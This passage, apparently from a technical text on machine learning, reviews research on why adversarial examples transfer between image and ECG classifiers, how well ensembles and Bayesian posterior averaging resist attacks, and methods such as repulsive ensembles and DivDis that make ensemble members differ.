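Another explanation, which Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022, is that adversarial examples exploit interference between features. A layer with $d$ units has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but if few features are active at once, a network can store many more than $d$ of them in overlapping directions. This is called *superposition*. It causes interference because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

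A hypothetical network with two hidden units illustrates this. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the amounts of evidence for four classes, and its task is to pick the class with the most. It stores classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. The scores for classes 1 to 4 are therefore $x_1 - x_3$, $x_2 - x_4$, $x_3 - x_1$ and $x_4 - x_2$.

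For the input $(1, 0.8, 0, 0)$, class 1 scores 1 and class 2 scores 0.8, so the network correctly answers class 1. Adding 0.3 to $x_3$ leaves class 1 with the most evidence but reduces its score to 0.7, so the network now answers class 2, even though the change was unrelated to class 2.

A second network might store class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3. It would score the altered input 1 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2, and so classify it correctly. The two networks' average scores are 0.85 and 0.65, so the ensemble is also correct. But if all the members have the first arrangement, they are all wrong.

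Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the training data determine how similar the arrangements are. They used a task of this kind with seven classes and two hidden units, and compared networks trained from different seeds:

- When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangements varied widely and 5% of attacks transferred.
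- When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to appear together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

Networks arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less with each other. When correlations in the data are strong, the random seed therefore has little effect on the arrangement. In a network with as many hidden units as classes, superposition was unnecessary, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example that left the true class unchanged all failed.

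The same interference appears in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification in vision transformers, and used the overlaps between the stored classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.89 with two units in that layer, but only 0.16 with ten. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 because it confined the activations to about six effective dimensions. The overlaps were similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on four datasets.

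These results show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have more than ten units in the layer before the final one and are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so interference between the ten classes is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability. Features in earlier layers might interfere more, but they are harder to identify.

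Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that store 100 features in 20 units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability rose with it except in one arrangement, where features form opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, they used a second network to decompose the activations into features, and found that adversarial examples activated up to 2.8 times as many features as normal images did. Nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in such networks, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of the networks' vulnerability it causes.

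### Whether superposition favours bugs or features

AI safety researchers have argued online about which side this evidence supports. A critic of the superposition account pointed out that networks with more features to learn also give an attacker more features to exploit, so we should expect the correlation that Elhage and colleagues found even if adversarial examples are features. He also cited 2022 work by Huang and colleagues, in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers need more superposition, the superposition account predicts that the narrow networks would be less robust.

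A defender of the superposition explanation saw no reason why narrow networks should have more superposition if they learn the same features with the same total number of neurons. A critic answered that a narrow layer must still hold more information per neuron. The defender also argued that superposition explains how adversarial examples could be bugs and still be so common, even in large networks.

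The later toy experiments answer part of the first objection. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. The attacks therefore used the overlaps, not just a larger supply of features.

Superposition explains the retraining experiments less easily. In the invented example, a new network trained on the altered inputs would learn that evidence for class 3 indicates class 2, and this association is useless on normal inputs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes activate combinations of useful circuits and that a new network can learn from these, but they do not test this.

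The change in the example is a bug in the sense that it adds no evidence for the predicted class. For an ensemble, that label matters less than whether the members share the weakness. Averaging removes the weakness when different seeds produce different arrangements, but not when the data force the same arrangement on every member.

### Measuring the mixture

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use an ensemble to measure how far an attack depends on shared features. They attack one network and give the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$ to four others, which differ from it only in their seeds. Let $\tilde f$ be the average prediction of these four. The measure is

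$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between natural images of the two classes}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they diverge. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's prediction as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class would. A value near 0 means that it hardly changed the prediction, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

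They applied the measure to successful standard attacks on ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
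| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the smallest successful changes were bugs, but almost none of the larger ones were. Bugs still exist at larger sizes, since Nakkiran's method found them in nearly every image at 8/255. But standard attacks follow the gradient, and once the size limit allows it, the gradient usually leads to features that the networks share.

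Two checks by Crawford and colleagues support the interpretation. They repeated Nakkiran's construction and trained networks on the resulting images with random target labels. These networks were 11.3% accurate on normal images, about the same as guessing. They also applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Images from standard attacks were still classified as the target label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of those from Nakkiran's method were classified as the original label again.

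The bugs seem to lie in places where the loss changes sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features more robust. Altering them took an average distance of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* cites the limited robustness of networks trained on images rebuilt with robust features as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues respond that only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 on such a network had a measure below 0.1. The network had apparently learned brittle features again through ordinary training, even from the rebuilt images.

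$JS_\Delta$ shows directly whether an attack on one network also changes the average prediction of others, but it cannot identify why several networks share a weakness. It is high if the same wrong labels or the same overlaps between stored classes make all five networks fail, just as it is for a predictive feature.

### How much averaging can help

An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can attack its average prediction instead of a single member. In the linear approximation, the average of $N$ networks has gradient $s + \frac1N\sum_m u_m$. If the individual parts are independent with expected squared length $\lVert u\rVert^2$, the expected squared length of this gradient is

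$$\lVert s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{N}.$$

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for the error that remains after averaging. The greatest effect of a change of length $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient, so averaging weakens the attack only by reducing the individual part.

If $s$ and $u$ both have length 1, a single network's gradient has length 1.41. The average gradient of ten networks has length 1.05, and it never falls below 1, however many networks are averaged. The attacker therefore never has to make the change more than 41% larger to compensate. If $s$ has length 0.1 and $u$ has length 1, the attacker needs a change three times as large against ten networks, and ten times as large against infinitely many.

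For the exact posterior average, $s$ is the gradient averaged over the posterior, so only weaknesses that the samples share should remain. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a twelve-network ensemble on handwritten digits and found it no harder to fool than a single network, which suggests that the networks shared most of their weaknesses. Testing this on the posterior requires a good sampler and an attack aimed at the averaged prediction.

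### Attacks on Bayesian networks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, ran this test on small convolutional networks with about 100,000 weights. They sampled some of the posteriors with HMC and approximated others with variational inference or with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The attack used ten posterior samples at every step, and the final prediction averaged 100:

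| Method | Digits, normal | Digits, attacked | Clothing, normal | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Single trained network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The HMC average was no more robust than a single network. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range for digits and 10% for clothing. With changes that large, a modest benefit from averaging might not show in the table, but Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and found no significant difference.

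Earlier researchers had reported the opposite. Carbone and colleagues in 2020, and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2022, argued that with unlimited data the gradient of the posterior average vanishes on images from the data distribution, so $s$ would be zero there. They reported that HMC kept 97% accuracy on attacked digits. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in that limit, but they found errors in the experiment code. After they corrected the errors, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 2.2%.

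One error was to average the members' gradients instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. If member $i$ gives the correct label probability $p_i$, the gradient of the ensemble's loss is

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla(-\log p_i).$$

The correct attack therefore concentrates on members that still give the right answer. If two members assign that answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the first receives 99% of the weight. A plain average weights them equally, which wastes half the weight on a member that is already wrong.

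The code also applied the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, a second time to values that were already probabilities. This flattens the loss and obscures the direction in which the attack should move. Very large scores also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to exactly zero. The networks appeared robust because the attack had no usable direction.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their test computed the gradient from one randomly chosen posterior sample, so it measured how well attacks on that sample transferred to the average, not how robust the average was. With the correct gradient and standard attack settings, accuracy fell to 0.04%.

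### Detecting attacks by uncertainty

Even if the averaged prediction is wrong, the posterior samples might disagree enough to reveal the attack. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of normal and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If every normal image is right and every attacked image is wrong, random rejection scores 50%. A perfect detector scores about 85%, and one that rejects all the normal images first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for these extremes, because they treat the accuracy curve as straight.)

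They used one attack that only tried to cause errors, and another that then also reduced the uncertainty:

| Method | Digits, errors only | Digits, errors and low uncertainty | Clothing, errors only | Clothing, errors and low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |

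With the approximate methods, predictions were often less uncertain on attacked images than on normal ones, even when the attack was not designed to reduce uncertainty. HMC did clearly better. On digits, it was somewhat better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. Better sampling therefore improved the detection of errors but did not prevent them.

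Uncertainty can fail to reveal an attack when nearly every posterior sample is confident in the wrong answer, as in the two-Gaussian example. Disagreement among the samples is more likely to reveal changes that affect only some of them, or that barely cross the boundary between classes. A weaker, single-step attack was indeed much easier to detect with all the methods.

Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that disagreement among dropout samples helps detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several errors in that experiment too, including faulty cropping of the noisy comparison images. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

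An attacker can also manipulate a system's uncertainty to make it reject the wrong images. When Feng and colleagues mixed digits with unfamiliar images of clothing, HMC separated them almost perfectly, with a score of 83.9%. After they altered only the clothing images to lower the model's uncertainty about them, the score fell to 47.2%, slightly worse than random rejection.

These results show that small networks remain vulnerable after posterior averaging, but they do not show that predictive features cause all of the remaining vulnerability. The samples could also share a pattern of interference, or a response to weights that the prior constrains too weakly, as with the corner pixels in the HMC experiments on noisy digits. Training new networks on images that fool the HMC average, with the attacker's labels, would help distinguish these causes. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the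 HMC posterior is robust for larger networks, because the computation was too demanding for them to run.

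## Methods that make ensemble members differ

Averaging can't remove an error that all the members share, so researchers have tried to make the members differ. Some want the ensemble to represent the posterior more accurately, while others want it to include hypotheses to which the usual prior gives little weight. These aims can conflict. In the earlier tank example, functions that use the tank's shape had 2% of the posterior probability and functions that use brightness had the rest. A better sampler would make about one member in fifty rely on shape. A method designed to include neglected hypotheses might make half the members rely on shape, which would misrepresent the posterior but could be much more useful.

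### Repulsion between members

In an ordinary ensemble, each member climbs towards a peak of the posterior, and nothing stops several members from reaching the same one. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes nearby members apart. They derive it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the members' distribution $\rho$ is from the posterior:

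$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\log \rho(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\log p(w \mid D)].$$

Ordinary training optimizes only the term of the divergence that contains the posterior. It leaves out $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\log\rho(w)]$, which is lower when the members are spread out. The full divergence falls fastest when each member moves in the direction $\nabla \log p(w \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w)$.

Nobody knows $\rho$ exactly, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from the members themselves. They use a kernel such as $k(w_i, w_j) = e^{-\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2/h}$, which is close to 1 for nearby members and close to 0 for distant ones. The update is then

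$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon \left( \nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)} \right).$$

The kernel's gradient points from $w_i$ towards $w_j$, so subtracting it moves $w_i$ away.

A model with one weight and a standard Gaussian posterior shows how the two forces balance. The posterior pulls a member at $w$ with force $-w$, which alone would bring every member to 0. If the members have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the exact repulsion is $w/s^2$, and the total force is $(1/s^2 - 1)\,w$. The members spread out when $s^2$ is below 1 and move together when it is above 1, so their variance settles at 1, the posterior variance.

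The kernel estimate is less accurate because it blurs the distribution. With $h = 0.4$, the blur adds 0.2 to the estimated variance, so even infinitely many members would settle at a variance of 0.8. Two members would settle at about ±0.47, a variance of only 0.22. The members therefore converge to the posterior only if their number grows without limit while the kernel narrows. Ten members give very little information about a density over millions of weights.

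### Weights and functions

Another weakness of repulsion between weights is that it hardly affects two members that compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, because they are already far apart in weight space. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between functions. They compared the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs, calculated how those outputs should move apart, and used the gradient of the outputs to turn this into a change in the weights.

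On a small regression problem with two clusters of training points, plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights gave too little uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Ensembles with repulsion between functions came close to the HMC posterior. The results on images were mixed. The detection score below is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a random familiar one. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for the networks trained on clothing images, and house numbers for those trained on CIFAR-10.

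| Ensemble | Clothing, accuracy | Clothing, detection | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.1% | 0.958 | 85.6% | 0.843 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.960 | 85.9% | 0.838 |
| Repulsion between functions | 91.3% | 0.971 | 84.9% | 0.791 |

D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improved on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but their function-space versions were less accurate on CIFAR-10. Those versions increased disagreement on the house numbers relative to normal test images. With disagreement as the detection signal, the score was 0.758, compared with 0.736 for the plain ensemble, but the plain ensemble scored 0.843 when total uncertainty was the signal. The benefit may be modest because the method compares functions on training inputs, where fitting the labels reduces disagreement, and so affects unfamiliar inputs only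 indirectly.

### The link to variational inference

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive several methods from one objective. They look for a distribution $Q$ over weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\, dQ(w) + \lambda\, D(Q, P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution such as the prior, and $D$ measures the difference between $Q$ and $P$. If $\ell$ is the negative log likelihood, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda = 1$, the minimiser is the posterior. Standard variational inference searches for it only among simple distributions, such as Gaussians. An ensemble has no such restriction, because its members can move anywhere in weight space.

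A plain deep ensemble corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so no term keeps the members spread out. Wild and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the probability that a member ends at a given local minimum equals the probability that its random start lies in that minimum's basin of attraction. This happened in the earlier one-weight example, where half of the members ended in a family with only 10% of the posterior. Wild and colleagues conclude that plain ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense, whereas Hoffmann and Elster had called them approximately Bayesian.

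Adding random noise of the right size to each training step restores the missing term. Each member then converges to the posterior without needing to interact with the others. Wild and colleagues also combine the noise with a repulsive force derived from another measure of difference, the maximum mean discrepancy. With infinitely many members and unlimited training time, this ensemble converges to the unique minimiser of its objective, which is generally not the Bayesian posterior, so repulsion alone doesn't make an ensemble Bayesian.

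On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best test likelihood on three, the noisy ensemble on three, and the noisy ensemble with repulsion on two. Wild and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner to the small number of members. They illustrate this with an ensemble of 20 trained on a loss that has 2,000 local minima. The members ended up in the same minima under all three methods, and 16 of them were alone in theirs. Repulsion hardly affects a member with no neighbours, and the noise was too weak to move members from one minimum to another. The random starts therefore largely determine which functions an ensemble this small contains, regardless of any theoretical guarantees for an infinite ensemble.

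### Agreeing on labelled data and disagreeing elsewhere

A repulsive ensemble that did converge to the posterior would still have the posterior's shared error. To include hypotheses that the posterior neglects, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains members to agree on labelled data but give different predictions on unlabelled data from the deployment setting. The method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, that each represent a different function.

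Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both fit the labels perfectly. The two classifiers disagree on the unlabelled photographs that show cows on sand or camels on grass.

DivDis penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled photograph and still rely on the same feature. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of 1 bit, whether they always agree or always disagree. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background have a mutual information of 0. Another penalty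 can keep each head from giving the same answer to nearly every photograph.

The heads now represent alternative explanations of the labels. To choose between them, DivDis asks a person to label the examples on which the heads disagree most, then keeps the head that is most accurate on them. It doesn't average the heads, because the average would give no clear prediction where they disagree.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which a spurious feature and the true one coincided completely. All the waterbirds in training were on water and all the landbirds were on land. The test included every combination, and the score was the accuracy on the combination that the classifier handled worst. Each method had two heads or members:

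| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The extra labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, which suggests neither of its members had learned to rely on the bird. An earlier method that makes the members' gradients perpendicular reached only 33.4% in Lee and colleagues' implementation, so not every kind of diversity helps.

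They also used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle, on which ordinary networks rely entirely on the digit. When digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated in training, the existing methods did no better than guessing on images that mixed the pairings, while DivDis was more than 75% accurate. A single label was enough to identify the better head. Maps of which pixels influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person could also have chosen between them by looking at the maps for a training image.

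DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the spurious correlation was incomplete. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method, JTT, when both were tuned with group labels. Without those labels, JTT's accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis's stayed at 55.0%.

These heads are not posterior samples. DivDis makes them differ even if one explanation has nearly all of the posterior probability, so the share of heads that give an answer does not indicate how probable that answer is. DivDis also depends on suitable unlabelled data. If all the unlabelled waterbirds were on water and all the landbirds on land, as in the labelled data, the unlabelled data could not distinguish the two explanations. If 90% of each group were, a correct bird classifier and a background classifier would not be independent, and the penalty would push at least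 one head away from its feature.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022). It also enforces agreement on the training data and disagreement on data from a different distribution, but it trains separate models one after another. They report that it reduces reliance on shortcuts and improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### Giving members different frequencies

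Members can also learn different features if they receive different parts of the input. Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, tried this on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each ensemble of three networks, one received the full signal, and the other two received complementary sets of its frequencies, separated by filters.

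They combined this with a penalty on similar features. The penalty measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations just before the final layer from those of a network trained earlier. Neither change added much training time.

The attacks altered each recording to fool the network that received the full signal. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy on two datasets, one with a single channel and four classes, the other with twelve channels and nine classes. The attacks are of intermediate strength:

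| Ensemble of three | One channel, normal | One channel, attacked | Twelve channels, normal | Twelve channels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 10.9% | 80.3% | 23.9% |
| Different frequencies | 86.8% | 32.1% | 79.8% | 16.3% |
| Feature penalty | 84.4% | 26.6% | 79.7% | 21.9% |
| Both | 85.6% | 54.5% | 80.3% | 31.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 58.2% | 58.4% | 37.3% |

The combination clearly reduced transfer without lowering normal accuracy. Different frequencies alone made the ensemble less accurate under attack on the twelve-channel data, but made its errors there easier to notice. The share of wrong predictions that counted as uncertain, averaged over all uncertainty thresholds, rose from 33% to 57%. However, more correct predictions on normal recordings also counted as uncertain.

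Because the attacks targeted one network, the experiment doesn't show how well the ensemble would withstand an attack on its averaged prediction. The earlier linear approximation suggests a limited benefit. Two networks that use non-overlapping frequencies have perpendicular gradients. If the gradients are equally long, an attacker needs a change only 41% larger to shift the average prediction as much as a single network's. Using more bands would weaken the attack further but leave each network with less of the signal.

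### The cost of diversity

Disagreement improves an average only if the members remain accurate. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, makes the trade-off exact:

$$\text{ensemble's score} = \text{members' average score} - \text{variance among members}.$$

Lower scores are better. If the members' scores average 0.10 and their variance is 0.03, the ensemble scores 0.07. If a method raises the variance to 0.05 but also worsens the members' average to 0.13, the more diverse ensemble scores 0.08, which is worse.

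Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether diversity gives an ensemble any benefit that a better single network lacks. They compared an ensemble of four averaged ResNet-18s with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the normal test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the normal images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

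Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles are unusually robust to distribution shift. A single network's accuracy on the original test set closely predicts its accuracy on shifted images. They measured this relationship in 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and found that it was nearly the same for ensembles, even those whose members had different architectures. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images than their members were, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on the original test set predicted.

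Variance among members also distinguished shifted images from normal ones less well than expected. An ensemble's total uncertainty can be measured as the sum of this variance and the members' average uncertainty. Variance was higher on shifted images, as other researchers had found, but it was nearly the same for shifted and normal images on which the members were individually about equally uncertain. In Abe and colleagues' demonstration of exact Bayesian inference, variance was higher on shifted inputs even after a similar adjustment for average uncertainty. They conclude that ensemble members should not count as true posterior samples. The comparison is some evidence for this, but it doesn't establish how the exact posterior of an image network would behave.

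*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, using methods that trade the members' individual performance for diversity. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of low-capacity models but often harmed ensembles of large networks, for which discouraging diversity was often harmless. Large networks already classify most inputs correctly, so pushing them to disagree in general may mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones. Mixing architectures and training methods avoided this damage, but using stronger members worked better. Abe suggests building ensembles from more powerful networks, even if they are less diverse.

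These findings are compatible with the bird experiment. The Brier identity concerns an average, while DivDis uses disagreement to choose which labels to request and then keeps one head. The shifts that Abe and colleagues studied, such as newly collected photographs and added blur, also leave a network's usual features partly useful. But when a spurious feature fits every training label, a stronger network may learn that feature more reliably. The results also don't rule out a benefit from members trained on different data, as when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues added ALIGN to a ResNet-50. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to match them is not always easy.

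### Why many large networks can behave like one

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature models, in which training changes only the final layer. They prove that when each member has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. The predictions of finite ensembles quickly approach those of a single model with the same total number of parameters. The results are exact without a penalty on the weights and approximate with a small one.

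A short calculation shows why, if the features are jointly Gaussian. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$ at a new input $x$, and $\phi_i(X)$ its values on the training inputs. With $K$ as the features' covariance, we can write

$$\phi_i(x) = K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\,\phi_i(X) + r_i,$$

where $r_i$ has mean zero and is independent of the training values. A member with final-layer weights $a_i$ predicts $\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x)$. Since it fits the labels, $\sum_i a_i \phi_i(X) = y$, and therefore

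$$f(x) = K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\,y + \sum_i a_i r_i .$$

Training determines the $a_i$ without using the new input, so the last sum averages to zero over members. This leaves the infinitely wide model's prediction, which is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $K$. If the Gaussian process prior is wrong, the ensemble and the wide model have the same error.

The last sum also causes all disagreement among the members. Its variance is the Gaussian-process posterior variance at $x$ multiplied by the expected value of $\sum_i a_i^2$. If the final-layer weights start at zero, that multiplier shrinks towards zero as the members get wider, so the members come to agree even though the posterior is no more certain. If the weights start at random, scaled so that the untrained outputs have covariance $K$, the multiplier approaches 1, which is consistent with the earlier result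 that training only the final layer can sample the posterior.
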